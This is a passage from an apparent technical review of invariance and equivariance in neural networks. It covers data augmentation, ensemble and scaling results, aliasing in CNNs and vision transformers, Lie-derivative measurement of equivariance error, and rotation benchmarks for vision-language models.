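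| Method | Invariance | Main condition | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Approximate | Training samples every transformation met in use | One run |
| Averaging, all members of a finite group | Exact | The group contains every transformation met in use | One run per member |
| Averaging, random sample | Approximate | Enough samples | One run per sample |
| Canonical pose | Exact | The pose rule follows the input exactly | One run, plus finding the pose |
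| Built-in layers | Exact, apart from grid and sampling errors | Equivariant layers exist for the group | One run, often with more memory and computation |

### Augmenting a network that is already equivariant

Wang and colleagues prove that augmentation adds nothing to an exactly equivariant network. Let L be the loss and suppose that transforming the prediction and the correct answer together multiplies it by a known factor χ(g). For an equivariant network,

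L(f(gx), gy) = L(g f(x), gy) = χ(g) L(f(x), y).

This is true for every setting of the weights, so the two sides also have the same gradient with respect to the weights:

∇L(f(gx), gy) = χ(g) ∇L(f(x), y).

Rotations leave the usual losses unchanged, so χ(g) is 1 and adding a rotated copy is like repeating the example, as in Lawrence and colleagues' argument about aligned data. For a change of scale, χ(g) is the scale factor, so adding a rescaled copy is like repeating the example with a different weight.

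The identity covers only the group built into the network, so a network with built-in quarter turns can still learn something from copies turned by 30 degrees. A network with a measurable equivariance error can also gain from augmentation, because the first step of the argument then holds only approximately.

Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Data Augmentation vs. Equivariant Networks*, compare the two routes in theory, for forecasts of systems whose behaviour changes over time. They prove upper bounds on the gap between a trained network's expected error and that of the best possible network. Each bound adds up four things:

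- how much the future differs from the training period;
- how flexible the network is, measured by how well it can fit random noise;
- a sampling term for the finite amount of data;
- how much the distribution of the data changes when the group acts on it.

The bound for equivariant networks is never larger than the bound for ordinary networks trained with augmentation. An ordinary network can represent more than just equivariant functions, and averaging the loss over an orbit does not change the loss of the equivariant ones. The augmented network is therefore at least as flexible as the equivariant one, and the flexibility term in its bound is at least as large. Its bound also has a term for asymmetry in the training data, which is zero if the data are perfectly symmetric. If the true symmetry is only approximate, a network that can deviate slightly from equivariance may have a smaller bound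 than either.

These are upper bounds, and Wang and colleagues point out that they can be arbitrarily loose, so a smaller bound doesn't prove a smaller error. The theory is consistent with the fluid experiments but can't predict the size of the gap in a particular application.

### Learning the range of augmentation

Augmentation requires choosing a range of transformations. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) analyses this choice using the group diameter, the largest change that augmentation can make to an input. Small changes keep the training data realistic, but the network still retains a lot of information about individual examples, which favours overfitting. Large changes reduce how much it retains, but the training data then differ more from the original data. The paper's bounds favour a moderate range, which suits a test set that resembles the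 original data. If the network must work at held-out angles, augmentation has to cover every angle met in use, even if accuracy on upright images suffers.

Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, let training choose the range. Their method, Augerino, turns each input by an angle θε, where ε is a random number between −1 and 1 and θ is the range. Since the angle depends smoothly on θ, training can adjust θ along with the weights. The objective is

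average over ε of ℓ(f(x turned by θε), y) − λθ²,

where λ is a small positive number. Without the last term, every range that agrees with the labels gives the same loss, and training has no reason to widen it. The last term rewards a wider range, so θ grows until some of the turned copies start to conflict with the labels and the loss rises steeply. To make a prediction, Augerino averages the outputs for several random turns.

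In one test, each picture showed one of two video-game characters, tilted by up to 45 degrees from either upright or upside down. The network had to name the character and say which way up it was. Augerino learned a range of rotations of about 45 degrees on each side, whether its initial range was too wide or too narrow. On randomly rotated digits, it learned to use all rotations and classified 98.9% of test digits correctly. When the task was to report the angle of a photographed face, the range shrank to 0.003 radians (about 0.17 degrees).

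Augerino also improved accuracy on ordinary test sets. With four random copies of each image, it scored 93.81% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.64% for a standard set of flips and crops and 90.60% without augmentation. With one copy, it scored 92.22%, slightly below the standard set. For predictions of a molecular energy level in QM9, the error was 52.7 thousandths of an electronvolt without augmentation, 38.3 with Augerino and 36.5 with hand-chosen random rotations and shifts, so a designer who knows the symmetry does better to specify it.

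There are two reasons not to rely on a learned range beyond what the data support. The first is that a limited range is not a group, so, as Benton and colleagues acknowledge, averaging over it does not by itself give invariance. Suppose the training cups are upright, the range is 45 degrees on each side, and the network gives "cup" a score of 1 within 45 degrees of upright and 0 elsewhere. For an upright cup, the average over the range is 1. For a cup tilted by 30 degrees, the copies lie between −15 and 75 degrees and two thirds of them score 1, so the average is 0.67. It falls to 0.5 at 45 degrees and to 0 at 90. In practice the network is nearly invariant within the range because it was trained to give the same label there.

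The second reason is that only conflicts in the training data stop the range from growing. In a set of upright digits, nines limit how far training can turn a six. If the set contained no nines, the reward for a wide range would widen it towards the full circle, even if the system had to read nines later. Where the data provide no evidence, the range reflects the designer's preference for wide ranges, as with Mouli and Ribeiro's default.

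### Ensembles of augmented networks

Augmentation can also produce exact equivariance in an ensemble, which averages the outputs of networks that have the same architecture but different random starting weights. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proved that this average is equivariant if the networks are infinitely wide and trained on all transformed copies, even though the individual networks are not equivariant. The proof covers finite groups and idealised training with infinitely small steps. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) removed the condition on width and extended the result to infinite groups, such as the group of all rotations, and to ordinary training with random batches and random transformations.

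They track the weights instead of the outputs. Let A be the weights of a network Φ, and let gA be the weights after g acts on them, which in a CNN means rotating every filter.

1. Turning the input has the same effect as turning the weights the other way and then turning the output: Φ_A(gx) = g Φ_{g⁻¹A}(x).
2. The augmented loss averages over the whole group, so it has the same value at A and at gA.
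3. Training that starts from gA therefore ends at the turned version of the weights that it reaches from A.
4. If A and gA are equally likely as starting weights, their trained versions are equally likely too.
5. In the average over all starting weights, replacing g⁻¹A with A changes nothing, so the average output for gx is g applied to the average output for x.

For every network biased towards pictures leaning left, there is an equally likely network with the opposite bias, and the two biases cancel in the average. No step of this argument depends on x, so the average is equivariant even on inputs unlike the training data. It is also equivariant throughout training, and even before any training.

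The proof requires the starting weights to have a symmetric distribution, which independent normally distributed weights usually provide. The architecture must allow the rotated version of any weights it allows, so a filter whose shape changes under a quarter turn is not allowed. The activation functions must be equivariant, and augmentation must draw uniformly from the whole group. Augmenting with only the 60 icosahedral rotations gives equivariance to those 60. The theorem concerns the average over all possible starting weights, which no one can compute.

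Nordenfors and Flinth trained a finite ensemble of 1,000 small CNNs on MNIST with random quarter turns. They measured how many of a test image's four orientations, on average, received the same label as the unturned image, so a score of 4 means perfect invariance. The ensemble scored 3.97 on MNIST test digits and 3.89 on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, which look nothing like digits. About 1% of the turned digits and 4% of the turned photographs received a different label. With filters whose shape changed under a quarter turn and ordinary starting weights, the scores fell to 3.91 and 3.66, which is still closer to invariance than the theory explains.

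Averaging one network's outputs over the four quarter-turn rotations of an input gives exact invariance to those rotations and takes less compute than using 1,000 networks. The theorem is more useful to someone who already has an ensemble for other reasons, since it explains why the ensemble is more consistent across orientations than its members.

### How much data a symmetry saves

Averaging also leads to a precise statement about data efficiency. In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi assume that every version of an input is equally common. Any predictor f then splits into two parts, f = s + a, where s is its orbit average and a is a remainder whose own orbit average is zero. The two parts are uncorrelated, in the sense that their product averages to zero over the data. If the correct answer y is invariant, its product with a averages to zero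 as well, so

average of (f − y)² = average of (s − y)² + average of a².

Therefore, replacing f with its average s removes the error due to a and adds none, and s is the invariant function closest to f.

For linear regression they calculate the size of the saving. The inputs have d independent, normally distributed features, the correct answer is a linear function of them plus noise with variance σ², and n is the number of training examples. If d₀ dimensions of the input are unaffected by the group and n is greater than d + 1, averaging the fitted predictor lowers the expected error by

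σ² (d − d₀)/(n − d − 1).

The benefit grows with the number of dimensions that the symmetry rules out and shrinks with more data. With the earlier figures of 100 examples and 50 features, 10 of them invariant, averaging the fitted predictor lowers the error from 1.02σ² to 0.20σ². Augmentation lowers it to 0.11σ², so applying the symmetry during training helps more than applying it afterwards.

If the assumption about the data fails, for example because most inputs are upright, the remainder a may be correlated with the correct answer, and removing it can discard useful information. Lawrence and colleagues found this harm when orientation helps to predict the label.

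### Training with more data and more computation

The formula for linear regression suggests that the advantage of a symmetry fades as data accumulate. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this with transformers in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* Each network received the surfaces of moving, colliding rigid objects at two moments and predicted the objects' positions at the next. The simulated data had 400,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects and 96 time steps. Rotations, shifts and reflections are exact symmetries of this task if the direction of gravity is part of the input and turns with the scene.

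They compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, an equivariant network of similar structure. Both treated the surface pieces as an unordered set and moved each object as a rigid body, so the standard network also had some symmetry built in. The first experiment fixed the training computation at 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and varied the number of different training examples over five orders of magnitude. With few examples, the equivariant network was far better than the standard one without augmentation. With augmentation, the standard network matched it, provided that training ran for thousands of epochs, or passes through the data. When training used each example only once, augmentation made no difference.

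In the second experiment, data were practically unlimited and Brehmer and colleagues varied the computation C from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The best achievable error followed the curves

standard: 1.03/C^0.268, equivariant: 0.14/C^0.236.

The equivariant network's error was about half the standard network's at every budget. Error falls slowly with computation, so closing that gap takes much more of it. According to the fitted curves, the standard network needs about 12 times as much computation to match the error the equivariant network reaches with 10¹⁸ operations.

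These are theoretical operation counts, however. Equivariant layers use many small steps that graphics processors run inefficiently, and Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same count could differ in actual training time by up to a factor of ten. That could cancel most of the advantage until someone optimises the equivariant code. They also tested only one task, with about a million times less compute than the largest language models used at the time.

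The exponents in the two curves are statistically compatible, so the equivariant network's lead stayed roughly constant. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a lead that grows. They trained four kinds of network to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms, which chemists need to simulate molecular motion. They used up to 34 million molecules, once each, and fitted error curves of the form F/C^γ. All four networks pass messages between atoms but differ in what the messages contain. The last two columns follow from the fitted exponents.

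| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent γ | Computation needed to halve the error | Data needed to halve the error, if model size is no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | No built-in symmetry | 0.14 | 132 times | 9.4 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.17 | 55 times | 5.9 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 15 times | 4.0 times |
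| eSEN | Features with finer angular detail | 0.40 | 5.6 times | 2.5 times |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same pattern when they measured training time on identical hardware, which answers the objection about operation counts. Within eSEN, raising the maximum degree of the features from 2 to 4 also improved the exponent. They have no theory for the size of the effect. Removing rotations hardly reduces the size of the problem, because rotations in space have only three degrees of freedom, while a molecule of n atoms has about 3n.

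The networks also differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC uses only rotation-invariant quantities, yet it scales better than EGNN, which keeps vectors, probably because its messages combine information about four atoms. The exponents therefore reflect detailed geometric features as well as equivariance. All models had to fit on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tested whether methods outside the network could close the gap, training on 1% of the data for 100 epochs. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network began to overfit. With augmentation, it returned to its old curve with an exponent of about 0.14, as if it had received fresh data, but eSEN's lead still grew with computation. Adding a penalty for wrong predictions on five rotated copies of each molecule made training take six times as much computation and left the exponent unchanged. Averaging predictions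 over rotated copies lowered the error by a constant factor, and the benefit soon levelled off as the number of copies grew. The split f = s + a suggests that this happens because averaging removes only the part of the error that varies with orientation, and most of the remaining error would be present in any orientation.

### The case for unconstrained networks

Several successful systems have nevertheless dropped equivariant layers. The best known is AlphaFold 3 (2024), Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit from equivariant architectures and chose ordinary networks with data augmentation, as did the developers of a 2023 system that generates three-dimensional shapes of small molecules. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh list several unconstrained networks that predict forces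 between atoms well. They also mention Orb, an unconstrained force model first trained, in a separate stage, to remove noise from structures. Their comparison doesn't include this kind of pretraining, so it doesn't show how Orb would scale.

Supporters of this approach cite what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson" in 2019, that AI methods relying on computation tend eventually to overtake those relying on built-in human knowledge. Ordinary layers are also simple, run fast on existing hardware and benefit from improvements made for language models. Rotation is an easy symmetry to augment because the formula for rotating atoms in space is exact, every rotation is equally plausible, and a program can sample from the whole group with very little computation.

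The scaling studies weaken the claim that large networks make built-in symmetry unnecessary, but they don't show that the choice made for AlphaFold 3 was wrong. They cover different tasks at much smaller scale, and their results conflict on whether the gap grows. A developer who cares about average accuracy on molecules in random orientations can reasonably choose whichever network trains better on the available hardware.

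High average accuracy does not guarantee invariance. A network trained with augmentation may predict a slightly different energy for a rotated molecule, and no theorem limits the difference for a molecule unlike those in training. Two methods can give exact invariance without changing the network's layers, so they can be added after training. One puts each molecule in a canonical pose and then runs the network once, and it is exact if the pose rule is exact. The other averages the network's predictions over a finite group of transformations, and it is exact for that group.

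## Measuring whether the finished network keeps the guarantee

The proofs for layers with built-in symmetry assume that a picture has no borders, that each layer computes a response at every position, and that transformations map pixels exactly onto pixels. Real networks usually break at least one of these assumptions. A network with an equivariant design can therefore still change its answer when the input moves, and the size of the change has to be measured.

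### A stride of 2 and a shift of one pixel

A layer's stride is the number of pixels its filter moves at each step. CNNs often use a stride of 2 to halve the width and height of a feature map, which saves memory and computation. Suppose only the fourth pixel in a row of seven is bright, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and a layer copies the pixel under its filter at a stride of 2. It keeps pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7, so its output is (0, 0, 0, 0). If the bright pixel moves one place to the left, the output is (0, 1, 0, 0). A final layer that adds up all positions should make the network invariant to this shift, but it gives 0 for the first row and 1 for the second.

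In a layer with stride 2, shifting the input by two pixels moves the output by one place, but strides multiply from layer to layer. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, put the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2, a deep CNN for photographs, at 60 in each direction, so exact invariance should hold for only one shift in 3,600 (60 × 60).

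Azulay and Weiss also measured the effect on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They shifted each photograph by one pixel, which no person would notice. When they did this by moving the crop, the top answer of ResNet50, a standard CNN, changed for 6% or 14% of photographs, depending on which of two published versions they used. When they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels and moved it inside a black frame, the answer changed for 20% or 29%.

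Training had included randomly shifted crops, but the resulting invariance held only for pictures like those in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for the test photographs most similar to training images, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least similar ones.

### Blurring first, or choosing the grid

The bright pixel was lost to aliasing, which happens when a grid is too coarse to represent fine detail, so the detail vanishes or turns into a false coarse pattern. The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before discarding values. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added this step to standard CNNs. On ImageNet, blurring made ResNet50 give the same answer for two shifted copies of a photograph up to 2.1 percentage points more often. Doubling the number of layers raised this rate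 by only 0.6 points. Blurring also improved accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

Blurring does not restore the guarantee, though. Azulay and Weiss show why with the row of seven pixels. The table gives the output for each position of the bright pixel, with the sum in brackets.

| What the layer does | Bright pixel in place 4 | Bright pixel in place 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every second value | 0, 0, 0, 0 (0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 (1) |
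| Blurs with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, then keeps every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 (8) | 1, 6, 1, 0 (8) |
| Does the same, then replaces values below 5 with zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 (0) | 0, 6, 0, 0 (6) |
| Keeps the odd or the even places, whichever have more energy | 0, 1, 0 (1) | 0, 1, 0, 0 (1) |

After blurring, the two sums agree. The nonlinearity then makes them differ, because it acts on each value separately and the two rows have different peaks. In Azulay and Weiss's tests, blurred networks still changed their answer for about 15% of the small photographs in black frames. A CNN with no strides was exactly invariant to shifts, even shifts of sizes absent from training, and was about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as one with strides, but it takes too much computation for large pictures.

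The last row of the table shows adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), which *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced. A stride of 2 can sample a picture on any of four grids, and APS keeps the grid whose values have the largest energy, for example the largest sum of squares. When the picture shifts by one pixel, the same values land on a different grid, so APS picks that grid instead. This is a canonical pose for the sampling grid, and it has the same weakness as other canonical poses when two candidates nearly tie. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares this fixed rule with a small network without strides that learns to pick the grid, and proves that both are equivariant. The proof covers whole-pixel shifts. A half-pixel shift changes the values, so no choice of grid can recover the original ones.

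### Alias-free transformers

Most recent image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. This step is a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width. Most vision transformers also add a code for each token's position, which breaks translation symmetry by design.

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) replaces every part that isn't equivariant to shifts, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel. The network has no position code. It reduces the resolution in several small steps, and before each step it removes detail too fine for the next grid. It also increases the resolution before each activation function to make room for the new detail the function creates, then filters the result and reduces the resolution again.

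The attention layers, in which tokens exchange information, also need a new formula. Let Q, K and V be tables computed from the tokens, with one row per position and one column per feature. Standard attention compares every position with every other, using softmax(QKᵀ)V, up to a scaling factor. Michaeli and Soudry use layers of the form

Q f(KᵀV),

where f can be any function. Each entry of KᵀV is a sum over all positions. A shift moves K and V together and leaves these sums unchanged, and the output then shifts with Q. This is also true for shifts by a fraction of a token, as long as the tables contain no detail too fine for their grid.

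They trained three versions of XCiT-Small, a transformer with this kind of attention, on ImageNet. The last two columns give the percentage of photographs that the network classified correctly at all 169 shifts on a grid, with steps of one pixel or half a pixel.

| Version | Accuracy | Same answer after a random whole-pixel shift | Same answer after a random half-pixel shift | Correct at every whole-pixel shift | Correct at every half-pixel shift |
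|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| With APS | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

The alias-free network is not quite exact because it keeps the usual smooth activation function. Replacing that function with a polynomial made the network exact but considerably less accurate. Training the alias-free network took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original and 98 with APS. All the shifts in the table are circular, so pixels that leave on one side come back on the other. Michaeli and Soudry also tried shifted crops, which imitate a moving camera. The alias-free network was again the most robust, but the proof does not cover these shifts because they bring new content into the picture.

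*Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) derives training objectives that suppress aliasing in the strided layers of convolutional networks. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) finds that a normalisation layer equivariant to whole-pixel shifts is also equivariant to fractional shifts only if it is free of aliasing.

### Borders, odd angles and steerable features

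A filter at the edge of a picture needs values from beyond the picture, and many networks fill these in with zeros. Suppose every pixel in a row is 1 and a filter subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour. The response is 0 everywhere except at the left end, where the neighbour is a padded zero and the response is 1. This mark stays at the edge when the picture's contents move. Later layers spread it inwards, so the network can use it to work out where an object is. Circular padding, which takes the missing values from the opposite edge, removes the mark. Zhang used circular padding in some tests so that any remaining error had to come from the layers themselves.

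To turn a picture by an angle other than a quarter turn, a program has to interpolate, that is, mix neighbouring values, which blurs the picture. Moving the row (0, 1, 0, 0) half a pixel to the right by averaging neighbours gives (0, ½, ½, 0), and moving it back the same way gives (¼, ½, ¼, 0). A network that rotates its own filters by interpolation introduces the same kind of error internally. Turning a square picture by 45 degrees also pushes about 17% of it out of the frame.

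Steerable features have a similar problem if the network applies ReLU to their responses at sampled angles. Take an arrow of length 1 and sample its response at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the arrow points at 0 degrees, the responses are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and their average after ReLU is 0.25. If it points at 45 degrees, the responses are 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 and −0.71, and the average is 0.35. The average should be the same for every direction, but it is about 40% higher at 45 degrees. With eight sampled angles it stays between 0.30 and 0.33, which fits Poulenard and colleagues' finding that more sampled rotations helped on unseen orientations.

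### The Lie derivative, and which layers cause the error

Testing with whole-pixel shifts misses the aliasing that activation functions cause, while testing with fractional shifts involves choices about how far to shift and how to compare layers of different sizes. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid most of these choices by measuring how fast the error grows as a transformation begins. Let g_t be a shift or turn by a small amount t. The Lie derivative of the network f at input x is

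Lf(x) = d/dt [g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0.

The inverse on the left undoes the expected change in the output. For an exactly equivariant network, the bracket equals f(x) for every t, so the derivative is zero. A classifier's output should not change, so there is nothing to undo. If the score for "cup" falls from 8.00 to 7.98 when the picture moves by a hundredth of a pixel, the derivative is −2 per pixel. The local equivariance error is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over the data, divided by the number of outputs.

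If the derivative is zero for every input and every direction of change, the network is exactly equivariant to all shifts or rotations, because a large shift or rotation is a sequence of tiny ones. Mirroring can't be built from tiny steps in this way, so it needs its own test. A small derivative measured on a finite set of images suggests equivariance but does not prove it.

The Lie derivative also obeys a chain rule. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

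L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x),

where df describes how f magnifies or shrinks small changes in its input. Suppose the first layer has an error of 0.1, which the second magnifies fivefold, and the second layer's own error is 0.3. The first layer then contributes 0.5 and the second 0.3, so the first is the better one to repair. Contributions from different layers can partly cancel, so their sizes need not add up to the size of the total.

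Gruver and colleagues applied this to pretrained classifiers. In CNNs, much of the error came from downsampling and activation functions. In vision transformers, the largest part came from cutting the picture into patches, and the other nonlinear layers contributed about equally to the rest. For ResNet50, each layer's share was almost the same for shifts, rotations and changes of scale, which suggests that aliasing is the common cause.

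In a comparison of 410 classifiers, more accurate networks had lower equivariance error. At equal accuracy, the error of CNNs was not significantly lower than that of vision transformers, although only CNNs have shift equivariance built into their design. Zhang's blurring method lowered the equivariance error of ResNet50, but larger models, more data or better training recipes lowered it more.

This comparison does not show that learned equivariance matches the symmetry guarantee. Most of the CNNs in it had strides that already broke the guarantee. For both CNNs and transformers, the error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images of tissue and retinas. Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on rotated digits and got a test error of 1.14%, against 0.68% for the best equivariant network they list. Training covered every angle,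 so this result measures accuracy only at angles seen in training.

### A test protocol

These results suggest the following procedure for anyone who has to check a finished network.

1. **Start with transformations that need no interpolation.** Circular whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns only rearrange pixels. If the design is exactly equivariant to them, the difference between f(gx) and g f(x) should be no larger than rounding error. Anything more points to strides, padding or a programming mistake.

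2. **Sweep the whole orbit, including transformations outside the built-in group.** A network with eight built-in angles can look perfect in a test at multiples of 45 degrees. Steps of 7 degrees would expose it. For shifts, the sweep should include fractions of a pixel.

3. **Report the worst case as well as the mean.** Mean accuracy counts every pair of image and transformation. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the answer is right for all its versions. The original XCiT-Small gave the same answer after 91.4% of random shifts, but its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% when one bad shift out of 169 was enough to fail. Since a sweep can miss the worst angle, the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one.

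4. **Estimate the error of the test's own resampling.** One control is to turn each image by the test angle, turn it back and run the network on the result. Any change in the output comes from interpolation and lost corners, not from the angle. This control interpolates twice, so it probably overstates the effect. Starting from a larger photograph, rotating it and only then shrinking and cropping it reduces the problem, and a circular mask on every image, including upright ones, keeps the visible area the same.

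5. **Go beyond the training range, in both the factor and the content.** The report should separate angles that augmentation covered from held-out ones. It should also include unusual images, since Azulay and Weiss found most of the instability there. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) follows the same principle for camera angles: it gives an image model example views from some angles and tests how well it outlines objects at others.

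6. **Report ordinary accuracy alongside.** Invariance does not make the answers right.

For a network whose outputs transform with the input, the equivalent of steps 2 and 3 is to compute the average and maximum relative equivariance error, ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖, over the sweep.

### How large models handle turned and oddly posed images

Large vision models usually have no built-in rotation symmetry, so their results on rotated objects depend on training. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on images of 51 everyday objects, shown upright and in random three-dimensional rotations. For each image, they chose between two names, so guessing would score 50%. Five leading vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones. People scored 98.9% on rotated objects with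 unlimited time, but 69.8% when the image appeared for 40 milliseconds.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, varied widely on the rotated objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, GPT-4o 84.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%, though all of these models are now out of date. The test is harder than a random sample of poses, because nearly half of the rotated images were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified. Turning a solid object in a photograph is also not a symmetry that a designer can build in, as the earlier example of two cars shows. According to Ollikka and colleagues, earlier work found that training with images rotated in the picture plane helps with such rotations but leaves networks weak on three-dimensional ones.

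*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify which of four quarter turns was applied to a photograph. This tests equivariance because the correct answer changes with the turn. A model could fail it and still name every object correctly. The table shows percentage accuracy on 50 photographs, where guessing would score 25%.

| Respondent | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
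|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| GPT-4o with voting | 86 | 88 | 80 | 86 |

In the last row, GPT-4o judged each photograph at all four further rotations, and a program subtracted the added angle from each answer and took the majority vote. This is orbit averaging with a vote in place of the mean. With a deterministic model and no ties, accuracy would be identical in all four columns. The remaining differences probably come from ties and the random order of the answer options. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raised its accuracy on upside-down photographs to about 80%, but its accuracy at 90 and 270 degrees kept rising and falling in turn. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released successors.

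Newer benchmarks find a similar weakness in judging rotations. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source models detected that an object had rotated with 84.2% accuracy, but averaged 39.2% when judging the rough size of the angle. Guessing would score 33.3%, and people scored 88.9%. Proprietary models did better but showed the same pattern. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that many models can read a text image both before and after rotation, yet score near zero when predicting from the original what the rotated version will show. Reading both versions is evidence of some invariance, but not of a general ability to work out what a rotation does.

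*Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?* (2026) applies the stricter scoring of step 3 to models that answer questions about 3D scenes. It counts from how many of four rotated viewpoints a model answers correctly. Scores dropped steeply for all the models as the required number of correct answers rose.

The software around a model can also undo the network's invariance or hide the lack of one. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) tested five models that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from several photographs. Phones often store a photograph sideways with a tag that records how to turn it. Photo viewers apply the tag, but the official image loaders for four of the five models ignore it, so those models receive a sideways image even though the photograph looks upright on screen. The models' confidence scores did not reliably warn of the resulting errors. A test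 that starts from correctly loaded images would miss this failure, so the sweep has to start from the files that users will supply.

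## Leaving the network to learn the symmetry from data

All the methods so far require the designer to know the symmetry group. Often the designer has only data, and the data cover some classes better than others. Perin and Deny (2025), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare this to a child who handles toys from every side but sees heavy furniture in only a few positions. Handling the toys gives the child evidence that turning an object does not change what it is. If a standard network could learn this from the well-covered classes and apply it to the others, designers would not need to build the symmetry in.

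If a program can apply every transformation in the group to each training picture, augmentation supplies the missing poses and the network doesn't have to generalize to them. It still has to generalize to changes that no program can apply to a photograph, such as turning a wardrobe to show its back.

### One digit without its upright pose

Perin and Deny set up this situation with MNIST digits and networks that had no rotation symmetry built in. They rotated every digit to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and removed all upright pictures of one class, for example the fives, from training. The training set still contained fives at the other seven angles and the remaining nine digits at all eight. An upright five is therefore a held-out combination, because training includes upright digits and fives but no upright fives. They ran the experiment once with each of the ten digits as the incomplete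 class, using a fully connected network (in which every unit receives every pixel), a small CNN and a small vision transformer.

All three networks were about as accurate on ordinary test pictures, which showed familiar combinations of digit and angle, as on their training pictures, but they were considerably less accurate on the missing upright digits. Perin and Deny tried training for more than 1,000 epochs because some networks show "grokking", a sudden improvement on new data long after they have fitted the training data. The longer training did not help.

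The networks improved with more training angles, and with enough of them recognised the missing digits. But adding angles also brings the nearest training pictures closer to the missing ones. With eight angles, the closest fives are 45 degrees from upright, while with 36 they would be 10 degrees away and look almost the same as an upright five. The networks could therefore have improved because neighbouring pictures look alike, without learning anything general about rotation. Perin and Deny's theory supports this explanation.

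### From networks to similarities

The theory replaces the network with kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts labels from similarities. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that gives a similarity score for two inputs. The prediction for a new input x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs,

Σ_i w_i k(x, x_i),

with the weights w_i chosen so that the formula reproduces every training label. The link to neural networks is a theorem that Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018. As the layers of a network become infinitely wide, and if its starting weights shrink with the width in the usual way, training it on the squared error gives the same predictions as kernel regression. The kernel in question, the neural tangent kernel, depends on the architecture and stays fixed during training.

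Now take one digit from each of two classes, A and B, with labels +1 and −1. Rotate each to N equally spaced angles and arrange the 2N pictures in a circle so that the classes alternate: A₀, B₀, A₁, B₁ and so on. One picture is missing from training, and the task is to predict its label. Let K be the table of similarities between all pairs of pictures. In an idealised dataset, the similarity of two pictures depends only on how far apart they are around the circle, so each row of K is the row above it shifted by one place.

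For a table with this structure, the eigenvectors are waves that repeat a whole number of times around the circle. An eigenvector of K is a list of numbers that K only multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue. The kernel easily fits waves with large eigenvalues. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1 form the fastest possible wave, which changes sign at every step and has eigenvalue λ_N.

Perin and Deny prove that the error on the missing picture is

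ε = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all frequencies).

The proof is short. Let t be the list of correct labels and δ a list with 1 at the missing picture and 0 elsewhere. Kernel regression is right on all the training pictures, so its values around the circle are y = t − εδ. It chooses the value at the missing picture that makes yᵀK⁻¹y as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives

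ε = δᵀK⁻¹t / δᵀK⁻¹δ.

Since t is the fastest wave, K⁻¹t = t/λ_N, so the numerator is 1/λ_N if the missing label is +1. The denominator is a diagonal entry of K⁻¹, and in a table of this kind every diagonal entry equals the average of the inverse eigenvalues.

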